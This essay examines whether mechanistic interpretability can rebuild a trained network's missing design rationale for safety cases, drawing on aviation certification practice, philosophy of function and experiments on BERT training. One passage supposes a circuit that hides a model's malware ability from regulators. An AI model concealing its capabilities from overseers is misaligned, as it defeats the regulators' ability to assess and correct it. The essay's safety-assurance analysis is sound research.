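# Mechanistic interpretability as after-the-fact reconstruction of design rationale

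## What design rationale does in safety assurance, and what trained networks lack

Design rationale is the recorded reasoning behind a design: what each part is for, which alternatives the designers rejected, and why. Engineers who build software for aircraft, railways or nuclear plants keep these records because someone outside the project has to judge whether the software is safe before people depend on it. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI, have no comparable record. Engineers choose how to train a network, but the training procedure sets its internal numbers, often billions of them.

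Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. If it works well enough, analysts might write the missing record of a network's design rationale by reverse engineering the finished network to describe what its parts do. To judge that idea, we need to know what such a record does in ordinary safety work.

### From a requirement to a line of code

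A requirement states what a system must or must not do. In civil aviation the main software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Developers who follow it refine requirements in steps, from high-level requirements that state what the software does to low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. An invented example is a warning for pilots who are about to land with the wheels up.

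| Level | Content | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew if the aircraft is about to land and any landing gear leg is not locked down. | The hazard analysis lists a wheels-up landing. |
| High-level requirement | Switch on the warning within 0.5 seconds when height is below 800 feet, airspeed is below 160 knots and any leg does not report "locked". | An aircraft this low and slow is normally landing, and 800 feet leaves time to climb away. |
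| Low-level requirement | Read all sensors every 0.1 seconds. Switch on the warning after three consecutive readings that meet the condition. | A vibrating sensor gives single false readings. Waiting for five readings could use up the whole half second. |
| Code | `if (count >= 3) warning = ON;` | Carries out the low-level requirement. |
| Test | Feed in 700 feet, 140 knots and an unlocked left leg; expect a warning within 0.5 seconds. | Checks the high-level requirement. |

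Traceability means documented links between these levels that an engineer can follow in both directions. Every requirement should lead down to some code and some test. If the system requirements also say that the pilot can silence the warning, but the links from that requirement stop before they reach any code, a function is missing. Every line of code should also lead back up to a requirement. Suppose a reviewer finds a line that suppresses the warning whenever the flaps are up, and no requirement mentions flaps. Either somebody forgot to write down the requirement, or the software does something nobody asked for and could silence the warning when the crew needs it. The reviewer may also find a constant, perhaps left over from an older aircraft, that nobody on the team can justify.

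The rule about three readings has a good reason, but it comes from the programmers and not from the system requirements. Under DO-178C, such a rule is called a derived requirement, and developers must report each one to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the links help. In the proceedings *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang et al., 2017), Patrick Mäder describes a controlled experiment in which 71 people carried out programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The experiment measured how well people change code they did not write, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

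### What the reasons add

A traceability link shows that a line of code belongs to a requirement, but not why the programmer chose three readings or whether the requirement still makes sense on a new aircraft.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a real example of this difference. The computers in both of its inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, shut down when the software failed to convert a number from one format to another. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this error. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about one of the three. The board found no justification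 for the decision in the source code, and judged that the large volume of documents had hidden it from outside review. The function that failed did not need to be running. Earlier Ariane models had required it so that an interrupted countdown could be restarted quickly, and the developers kept it for commonality with those models.

Yet the same board praised the programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents, even though an essential assumption was hard to find. One recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was therefore to review all flight software for implicit assumptions, both in the code and in the documents that justify it.

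In many industries, requirements, links and reasons come together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A contributor to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, called complete traceability from safety requirements to implementation and tests the "backbone evidence" of such a case. DO-178C lists objectives but does not require a safety case, and it leaves the argument connecting those objectives to safety mostly unstated.

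Holloway and Graydon (2018), working at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out to recover that argument in *Explicate '78*. They began with the least critical class of software to which the standard's objectives apply. The argument for this class concludes that the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety. Its two premises are that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfactorily refines the high-level requirements. Alone, these premises establish only that the software is correct, and software that faithfully carries out a dangerous requirement is also correct. Holloway and Graydon point out that the step from correctness to safety holds in aviation because a separate process analyses the hazards, supplies the requirements and examines the derived ones. Trace links therefore support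 a safety claim only if the requirements they lead back to rest on a sound hazard analysis.

Holloway and Graydon's attempt is also a small trial of after-the-fact reconstruction, with mixed results. They recovered the structure of the argument well enough that no one at their public presentations strongly doubted its fidelity. But they mostly could not recover why a given set of premises should be enough for its conclusion. Because they had decided to speculate as little as possible, in those places they simply stated that satisfying the objectives is enough. The committee behind the standard had largely agreed on which objectives were needed, but had agreed little on the reasons. Holloway and Graydon concluded that such reasons are "difficult, perhaps often impossible, to discern after the fact". Although they were studying a standard rather than a program, people had written it and had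 finished less than a year before the project began, so a trained network is presumably a harder case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that more testing cannot replace design rationale. Aerospace systems, it argues, are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduce the chance of harm, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing is one step among many. The paper criticises the recent literature on safety cases for the most capable AI models, much of which argues, after development is over, that a model is safe because its developer could not find a problem with it.

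In the landing gear example, a test with one false sensor reading covers only that reading, while the rule of three consecutive readings, if the code implements it properly, covers every isolated false reading, including those nobody tried. A decision with a known reason therefore supports a general claim that a list of passed tests does not. But the argument of Feakins and colleagues also partly counts against reconstruction, since a rationale that analysts write after training is itself a justification after development. It might explain how the network behaves on untested inputs, but it cannot show that anyone took care while building it.

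### How a network gets its design

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, go to a layer of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is called its activation. Further layers do the same with the activations of the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

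Training starts from random weights. In the simplest form, the training program feeds in an example with a known right answer and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from that answer. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

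The program repeats this over many examples until the errors are small.

Suppose a team replaces the landing gear code with a small network of five inputs (height, speed and three leg sensors), ten middle neurons and one output. It has sixty weights, not counting a constant that each neuron adds. The team trains it on thousands of recorded approaches labeled "warn" or "do not warn", and it passes every test. The 800-foot threshold is probably not in any single weight. It arises from many weights together, and it may be 790 feet when the left leg is unlocked and 830 feet when the right one is. If an assessor asks why a particular weight is 0.37, the team can only reply that training produced this value while reducing errors on the examples.

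The team can record the reasons for the decisions it made, such as which approaches to include, how many neurons to use and when to stop. That record covers the training process but not the resulting network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Looking inside: features, circuits and ablation

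*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a set of reverse engineering techniques for uncovering the algorithms that networks compute. Barez and colleagues require such work to deal with a network's internals, not only its inputs and outputs, and to support causal claims by intervening on those internals.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as a concept, and it may spread over many neurons. In the landing gear network, a feature might stand for "at least one leg is unlocked". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular behaviour, for example the path by which that feature combines with low height to switch on the warning.

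Ablation can test such a description. The researcher removes a component's activity, or replaces it with something neutral such as its average value, and sees how the output changes. If the warning no longer responds to unlocked legs but still responds normally to height and speed, the ablation supports the description. Intervening matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. However, a successful ablation doesn't show that the description is complete. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

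### The gap as certification specialists describe it

People who certify aircraft have described the problem in terms close to those of the landing gear example. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee on AI in aviation, which set out its concerns in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). A slide in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an FAA meeting, summarizes them. Existing certification assumes that humans designed the software for other humans to understand, and that its source code can be traced to functional requirements. But in machine learning, the machine produces the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

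Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that tracing in both directions lets developers justify each line of code in the aircraft by the requirement it implements. A trained model is a large mathematical expression whose weights cannot be traced to requirements, so developers cannot use traceability to show that the implementation is complete, and they cannot rule out unintended behaviour by the usual means.

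Part of the problem is that the requirements are already incomplete before training starts. Vidot and colleagues give the example of software that detects a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather, light conditions and sensor states, so developers collect millions of images and hope that these fill in what the written requirement leaves out. Anyone who reconstructs the record therefore has to supply both the missing links and the detailed requirements at which they would normally end.

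Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) address the safety argument most directly, in argument templates for autonomous systems written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They list unclear traceability as a "defeater", meaning a reason to doubt a claim in the argument. Developers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the parts of the model that handle it. They can therefore show that individual examples are covered, but not that the requirement is met in general. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing and more precise requirements, but acknowledge that these may reduce the doubt without removing it. That seems right, because more tests only cover more individual examples.

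Standard measures of test coverage do not solve this problem either. For its most critical class of software, DO-178C calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. This forces testers to exercise every branch of the code. But as *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) observes, a network whose neurons all apply the same smooth function has no branches, so a single test case satisfies the measure.

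In the 2017 proceedings of Antoniol and colleagues, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where a trace should end, if not in code. Using the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians, they questioned whether the links have to point to specific parts of the neural network or whether pointing to the training images of pedestrians is enough. They saw three possible end points: a "safety cage" around the network, which would leave the network itself opaque; the training and test examples; and the inside of a human-interpretable model of the network. In the same year, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* proposed replacing the link from specification to code with "neuron-to-feature traceability", an early form of the idea this report examines.

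### The proposal

Under the proposal, analysts use mechanistic interpretability to divide the computation behind a finished network's safety-relevant behaviour into features and circuits. For each one, they write a description of what it does, precise enough to test by ablation, which takes the place of a low-level requirement. They link each description upward to a high-level requirement and downward to the weights and activations that carry it out. They then look for requirements that no circuit meets and for circuits that affect the behaviour but that no requirement covers. They add the links and descriptions to the safety case as evidence alongside the tests.

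In aviation, engineers working under the DO-178 standards sometimes recover requirements from finished code, which is a partial precedent for reconstructing a network's design rationale. The reconstructed record would lack the rejected alternatives that a good design rationale includes, because nobody weighed alternatives for the individual weights. It could instead describe what each part contributes and what happens without it. The record's usefulness to an assessor depends on its faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely its descriptions match the computation the network performs, not only its outputs. Completeness is how fully they account for everything in the network that affects the behaviour in question.

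## Conceptual arguments: what a mechanism can and cannot say about why a network behaves as it does

Even a faithful and complete description of a network would leave some of an assessor's "why" questions unanswered. For example, the programmer who wrote the landing gear rule that waits for three sensor readings can explain how the rule produces a warning, what the delay contributes, how the rule got into the code and why it belongs there. All four explanations go back to one decision. Nobody made such a decision about the parts of a trained network, so each explanation needs its own evidence.

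### Four questions about a brightness cue

Take an invented camera system that looks for a runway ahead of a landing aircraft. Its network turns each image into a score, and the system reports a runway when the score is above 1. Analysts find that the score depends mainly on two features. B is active when the image contains a strip that is brighter than its surroundings, and M is active when there are painted runway markings. Roughly,

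score = 0.9 × B + 0.6 × M

On a dry runway in sunshine, B is 1.0 and M is 0.5, so the score is 1.2 and the system reports the runway. On a wet runway at dusk, the markings are just as clear, but B drops to 0.2, so the score is 0.48 and the system misses the runway. A sunlit farm road has no markings, but its B of 1.2 gives a score of 1.08, so the system wrongly reports a runway.

| Question | Answer for B | What settles it |
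|---|---|---|
| How is the output produced? | Early neurons compare neighbouring patches, B adds up the differences along a strip, and the last layer multiplies B by 0.9. | The circuit, confirmed by interventions |
| What does B contribute? | It finds distant runways whose markings are too small to see. | The circuit, tests without B, and a choice of which ability to explain |
| How did B come to be there? | Perhaps most training photographs showed pale concrete in sunshine. Perhaps the random starting weights already responded to brightness. | The training images, copies of the network saved during training, and retraining |
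| Why ought B to be there? | As the main cue it ought not to be, if the system must work at dusk and on wet runways. | The requirements and the hazard analysis |

The circuit alone shows only how the network produces its output, and often for fewer inputs than analysts would like. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath open a joint report from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups by comparing AI models to living organisms, because the mechanisms of both emerge without anyone programming them. Later in the report, their co-authors call the graphs that researchers trace through language models "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, an analyst who has traced B through one image must compare many images before describing a general rule.

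Whether a network ought to contain a particular circuit depends on a standard from outside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Analysts using standard methods might label all three "deception". Developers should remove the first and keep the other two, but they can only tell them apart if they have a view about who is entitled to what information.

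The circuit still helps with this question. An assessor who knows that B tracks brightness will ask about dusk and wet asphalt, while one who sees only a high test score may not.

### Algorithms, tasks and assumed designs

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of why explaining how a system works differs from explaining why it works that way. *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which people can understand an information-processing system: what it computes and why that suits the task, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In Marr's example, an engineer who takes apart a cash register can learn how it carries digits, but addition is the right operation because of the rules of shopping. Under those rules, a customer who buys nothing pays nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill.

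A circuit describes a network at the level of its algorithm. Analysts can often work out from it what the network computes, but whether that computation suits a task such as runway detection depends on facts about concrete, grass and weather. Researchers who analyzed a small network for modular addition had trained it on that task themselves, so they knew what it ought to compute. The runway team also knows what it wanted, but its network computes something slightly different, which agrees with runway detection on most of the training images.

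The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "design stance" for predicting a complicated object's behaviour by assuming that it works as its makers intended. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing its mechanism, but the prediction fails if the clock is broken or they have mistaken its purpose. An analyst who labels B "the runway feature" takes the design stance without a designer's intention to support it. On sunlit runways, that label predicts the same activations as the accurate one, "bright strip". The two labels predict different activations on farm roads and wet runways, which are the cases that matter most for safety.

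Dennett also held that there can be reasons nobody ever had. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that it will get more food, but the chick doesn't know this. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" and attributed them to natural selection. If training produces them too, a network has a design rationale of a sort, and analysts could hope to discover it. Whether training does produce them depends on what it means for a part to be *for* something.

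### Function as contribution and function as history

Philosophers have two main accounts of function. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) defines a part's function relative to an analysis of something the whole system can do. The part has the function of doing X if and only if it can do X in the system and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to the part's ability to do X. In the example, the part is B, X is signalling a bright strip, and the system's capacity is the network's ability to find distant runways.

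This is almost a definition of circuit analysis. It also shows that a function is relative to the capacity the analyst wants to explain. If the analyst wants to know how the network mistakes roads for runways, B functions as a source of false alarms. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and argue that the best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

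Cummins also argued that such an analysis explains more if the parts are much simpler than the whole, if they differ from it in kind, and if much of the explanation comes from how they are organised. By this standard, an account of runway detection that relies on a "runway feature" explains little, while one that starts from differences in brightness between patches explains more.

Another of Cummins's examples is the left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood even though someone with a healthy right kidney could manage without it. Similarly, B may be part of how the intact network finds runways even if ablating it changes nothing because another feature takes over.

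However, Cummins denied that a part's function explains why the part is there. Suppose a stone falls onto a mosaic in a ruined building and sticks there, and local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. A visitor who takes it for a sundial is right about what the stone does, but wrong to think it is there because it casts a shadow. Cummins held that a function can explain a part's presence only when someone put the part there deliberately.

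In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright defines a part's function in terms of why the part is there. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a more detailed historical account. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did something, and it exists because they did it. The heart's proper function is to pump blood, because ancestors' hearts pumped blood and this helped those ancestors pass on the genes for hearts.

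Millikan's main argument for looking at history is that things can fail to perform their functions. A can opener too damaged to open cans is still for opening cans, whereas on Cummins's account a part has a function only if it can perform it. Safety engineers side with Millikan here, since a broken height sensor is still supposed to measure height.

If purpose depends on history, as the historical account holds, then nobody can establish it by reverse engineering the finished weights alone. Millikan imagines an exact double of a living person that comes together by cosmic accident, and accepts that its heart would not have the proper function of pumping blood, because it lacks the right history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of the runway network. Analysts would find the same circuits in both networks. On Cummins's account, B would have the same function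 in both, but on Millikan's it would have a function only in the trained one.

Millikan plays down such cases by pointing out that, in the real world, nothing so intricate lacks a suitable history. This is a fair reason to think that some parts of a working network have purposes, but a much weaker reason to think that any particular part does.

### Training as a source of purpose

The historical account could still help the proposal, because a trained network has a history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models go through a form of artificial selection during training, and that the function of a configuration of weights is the role it plays in reducing the loss. On this view, training gives parts of the network a purpose without a designer, as natural selection does for parts of organisms.

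The arithmetic of training supports part of this argument. Suppose that early in training the connection from B to the output has a weight of 0.20, and that on the current images the loss falls at a rate of 3 per unit increase in the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.20 − 0.01 × (−3) = 0.23. After many such steps the weight reaches 0.9. It is this large because larger values reduced the loss, which fits Wright's definition well.

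Explaining a part by what it does works better, in one respect, for trained networks than for evolved organisms. Cummins objected that natural selection does not explain why an organism has a given organ, because mutation produces the genetic plan regardless of what the organ does, and selection only removes bad plans. A training program, by contrast, computes each change to a weight from the effect of that change on the loss.

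Millikan's definition fits networks less well, because a single network is not a copy of successful ancestors. But Millikan also allows "derived" proper functions, which a product gets from the function of the device that made it. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that this idea covers the products of selection within a single lifetime. Engineers build a training program to produce networks with low loss, so those networks could perhaps derive a purpose from it.

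Philosophers have used related theories to ask what the internal states of networks represent. Coelho Mollo (2023) argues in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models, especially those trained further on human feedback, have the kind of causal history that gives internal states meaning. Mallory examines one algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, and concludes that these lists describe the contexts in which words appear.

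Mallory's conclusion points to a limit on what an assessor can get from this kind of purpose, because the algorithm learns from contexts. By the same reasoning, training could at most give B the purpose of telling runways from other things in the training photographs. The team wanted a detector that works in rain and at dusk, but training covered those conditions only if the photographs showed them. So even if the argument from selection succeeds, the purpose it gives B may differ from the one in the requirements.

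### Accidents and leftovers

A second objection is that some parts may have no such purpose. A neuron that happened to respond to brightness before training may keep doing so because training changed it little. Other parts may be side effects of useful changes elsewhere, or may have been useful only early in training.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, made this point in the essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Saphra uses "creationists" for researchers who explain a finished model without looking at how it developed. They risk telling just-so stories about the purpose of whatever they find. Saphra compares a model's leftover parts to the human tailbone and its side effects to junk DNA.

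Ablation can make a leftover look essential. Suppose that in another version of the runway network, B adds 0.5 to the score, and that later in training a neuron C, which responds to the same pixels, came to subtract 0.5. Together they contribute nothing. But if analysts ablate only B, C still subtracts 0.5, so an image that scored 1.2 now scores 0.7 and the system misses the runway. They would conclude that B is essential, although removing both B and C would have no effect. Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, describes this possibility and also the reverse error of dismissing a part that looks idle in the finished network but may have been necessary for learning what came after it, as webbing for gliding can precede wings.

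The objection does not defeat the Cummins kind of function. If B and C cancel out, a good enough analysis of the finished network will find C and show that the pair does nothing. But an analyst who moves from "the network does worse without this part" to "this part is there because the network needs it" is making a claim about the network's history.

### Experiments on training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tested such a claim on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT contains attention heads, components that determine how much each word in a sentence draws on every other word. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads.

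That seemed to show that BERT needs the heads for grammar. But Saphra reports that across 25 separately trained models, those with more of this structure were not significantly better at grammar or at filling in words. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at training itself. They found that the structure appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, and that a jump in the model's grammatical ability soon followed.

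To find out whether one caused the other, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = original loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The averages below were measured after 100,000 steps, across three models trained from different random starts under each condition. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model ranks the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would give 0.50.

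| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words (lower is better) | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Permanently suppressing the structure prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which is better evidence that the structure matters than ablating a finished model could give. The effect is only partial, since a score of 0.67 is still well above guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty may also do harm that has little to do with grammar, because it discourages attention to grammatically related words, which are often the most informative ones in a sentence.

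Models in which the structure was briefly suppressed had a slightly lower loss than models left alone, although the difference was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that the structure competes with another useful strategy early in training. So a part can be important to a network and still develop at a time, or to a degree, that isn't best for the network. The fact that a part emerged from training and is useful is therefore weak evidence that it ought to be there in that form.

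Experiments like this could also supply some of the rejected alternatives that a reconstructed record otherwise lacks. The runway team could retrain the network on images with randomly altered brightness. If the new detector works just as well using markings and shape, the brightness cue was avoidable, and the team has a documented reason to reject it.

Such work needs copies of the network saved during training, or enough computing power to train it again, and an outside assessor may have neither. It is also less common than the study of finished models. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what mechanisms networks learn, and much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. As an example of this newer work, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks features across saved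 copies of language models and finds that most begin to form around a specific point in training. Knowing when a feature began to form narrows down its possible causes but does not identify them.

Saphra's general claim has become stronger over time. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra said that without knowing a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". That goes too far if "why" includes what a part contributes. Saphra was more careful in the 2023 essay, acknowledging that people knew the purpose of eyes long before anyone knew about evolution, and that researchers can establish simple facts about a network from its final state.

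### The same doubts about ordinary software

Software engineers had similar doubts about programs that people did write. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that no real project derives its design step by step from its requirements. Customers do not know exactly what they want, important details emerge only during the work, and designers make mistakes or reuse ideas they already like. They still advised teams to write the documents an ideal process would have produced. They compared this to mathematics, where a published proof is usually much tidier than the process of finding it.

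Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads: an understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to change it sensibly. In one of Naur's cases, a second team took over a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, and set out to extend it. The team had the full program text, written discussions of the design and advice from the original team. Yet the original team saw at once that several of the new team's proposals ignored facilities the compiler's structure already offered, and added patches that would have spoiled the design. Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild such a theory from documents alone.

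Naur's argument applies oddly to trained networks because nobody ever held the theory of one. Analysts are building the first such theory, with no original team to correct them. But Naur was mainly concerned with people who have to modify a program. An assessor judging a network with fixed weights doesn't need to understand it as deeply as someone modifying it would, at least until someone retrains it.

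Ted Biggerstaff, Bharat Mitbander and Dallas Webster argued in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993) that no one can deduce the human concepts behind a program from its code. A tool can recognise from a program's structure that it searches a table, but to recognise that it reserves an airline seat, someone has to know about airlines and use clues such as variable names and the programmers' comments.

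A network has no comments or variable names, so its analysts have fewer clues. Williams and colleagues describe the corresponding problem by distinguishing a "vehicle", the internal activity that carries information, from its "content", which is what that activity represents. Researchers often call both "features". The runway analysts can show that B is a vehicle that affects the score by intervening on the network. To decide whether its content is "runway", "pale concrete" or "bright strip", they need someone to think of these possibilities first, and then they need images that separate them.

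### What a later rationale can still do

Much of this matters little to a safety case, because its claims about how a system will behave depend on what is in the system, however it got there. Readers can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Similarly, the rule of three readings protects the landing gear warning from isolated false readings even if the programmer chose the number by accident. A rationale written afterwards can therefore support assurance, as long as it is true of the artefact.

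I think this reply succeeds for claims about what a part contributes. But anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that the part is there *because* of its contribution, unless somebody has studied the training history. They must also give up using the record as evidence of careful development, which Feakins and colleagues consider essential. The reply then depends entirely on the record being "true of the artefact". Parnas and Clements had designers in mind, who know what they built and which alternatives they rejected. Analysts of a network have no such knowledge, so they must establish every entry by experiment.

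The reply also leaves other people to decide what ought to be there. If the runway analysts wrote "the system shall detect bright strips" as a requirement and then linked B to it, the link would match perfectly but be worthless, because the requirement would only restate what B does. Aviation guidance on reverse engineering has a rule against restating code as requirements for this reason. An accurate entry for B would record that it responds to bright strips, that it helps to find distant runways in sunshine, that its origin is unknown until someone retrains the network, and that it meets no requirement for landing at dusk. The last point is the most useful to an assessor, and the analysts can record it only if someone has already decided that the system must work at dusk.

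## Certification records and a survey: reverse engineering of aviation software

Aviation engineers who write requirements for finished code also depend on outside knowledge of what the system should do. Official rules have allowed this work since 1992, and one company kept count of what its engineers found.

### Code that arrives without its requirements

According to the textbook chapter *Software Reuse*, most aviation software projects derive from existing systems, and completely new designs are rare. Teams therefore inherit or buy a lot of code, and some of it comes without the documents that certification requires. Its programmers may have written it for an industry that doesn't mandate low-level requirements. An open-source project may publish little besides its code. A team may keep a quick prototype because it works. Even a new program contains code its programmers never saw, because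 the compiler adds library routines to support programming-language features.

Older aviation software can also lack necessary documents when it is put to a new use. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level D, where the effect would be minor. A manufacturer that wants to use Level C software for a Level A function needs evidence that the original Level C approval did not require.

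Rierson and Lingberg (2003), in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, define reverse engineering broadly as creating life cycle data when the data never existed, cannot be found, is inadequate or is unavailable to the developer. Life cycle data is the aviation term for plans, requirements, design documents, tests and review records. When the data never existed, the engineers may be writing down requirements that nobody ever had clearly in mind.

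### What DO-178B and DO-178C allow

Section 12.1.4 of DO-178B, on upgrading existing software to meet the standard, lets developers use reverse engineering to regenerate missing or inadequate data. DO-178B defined reverse engineering as extracting design information from source code. DO-178C widened the definition to developing higher-level software data from existing data. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the circular in which the agency accepts DO-178C, directs manufacturers to section 12.1.4 when the software level of their older software is too low for its new use.

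Another passage of DO-178B conflicts with this permission. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a study for the FAA, explains that section 5.2.1a requires developers to produce low-level requirements from high-level ones. Developers who start from the code cannot comply with the literal wording. The parts of the standard on verification are more neutral, because a reviewer can check whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones regardless of which came first. Romanski and colleagues wanted the FAA to settle the conflict with new guidance, because without it each certification office was judging each proposal by its own criteria.

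### What worried the regulators

The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, set out its concerns in a June 2003 position paper, CAST-18. The FAA's web page about the group, *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, describes such papers as neither policy nor guidance. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its past papers.

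Romanski and colleagues list the concerns in CAST-18 and answer them one by one. Many are about missing knowledge. The people who understood the code may have left, so nobody can say why an element is there or whether an odd line is a mistake. If the software lacks a safety function that the aircraft needs, requirements written from the software will lack it too. If the trace links have gaps, reviewers cannot tell wanted functions from unwanted ones. CAST also worried about code that was still changing or had no service record, and about applicants whose plans described only conventional development, so the authorities learned of the reverse engineering late.

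Romanski and colleagues usually reply that a proper review would catch the problem and that conventional projects have it too. This is fair for a broken link or a missing interface description, which a reviewer can see, but less convincing for a missing function, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what should be there.

Rierson and Lingberg were also concerned about motives. They wrote that some developers proposed only to generate the documents, with no intention of building in quality. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety arguments for AI models that developers write after the fact. Rierson and Lingberg did not reject reverse engineering, but they wanted it to establish that the recovered data is correct, that people understand what the software does, and that the software does what the system requires. Lingberg later sat on the FAA team that reviewed the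 study by Romanski and colleagues.

### From code to requirements, step by step

In 2009 the FAA contracted two companies, Verocel and Certification Services, Inc., to do that study. Verocel's business included producing certification documents by reverse engineering. In the announcement by Verocel (2009), DeWalt, chief scientist at Certification Services, said the practice was widespread and the guidance on it was misunderstood. The authors therefore had long experience with the work and a commercial interest in seeing regulators accept it.

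Their framework describes how a team should proceed. Suppose the code for the landing gear warning survives but all its documents are gone. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The team puts the code under configuration control. It gives every file a version number and stores it so that anyone can retrieve the exact copy. Otherwise nobody can tell later which version the requirements describe, or whether the requirements came from the code at all.
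2. Engineers check what they can without requirements, such as whether the code follows a coding standard and is consistent with itself.
3. An engineer writes low-level requirements from the code and from any other surviving material, and records a trace link for each. If the engineer finds that a sensible requirement would demand something the code doesn't do, such as checking that a memory address is valid before using it, the engineer files a problem report immediately.
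4. A reviewer checks the new requirements for consistency with each other and with the project's standard for writing requirements.
5. A reviewer compares the code with the requirements. Either may turn out to be wrong.
6. The team repeats the process one level up, writing high-level requirements from the low-level ones and linking them to the system requirements.
7. A subject matter expert, someone who knows what the product ought to do, judges the high-level requirements. The team records disagreements as problem reports and passes any derived requirements on for safety assessment.

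Tests come afterwards. In the projects that Romanski and colleagues describe, engineers wrote them from the recovered requirements, as they would in conventional development.

The expert may be an autopilot specialist, a mathematician or the original programmer. Romanski and colleagues think a complex system will need several experts, since few people know both the aircraft and the details of the code. Conventional development needs the same knowledge, but at the start, when somebody writes the requirements.

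### What the code cannot tell its readers

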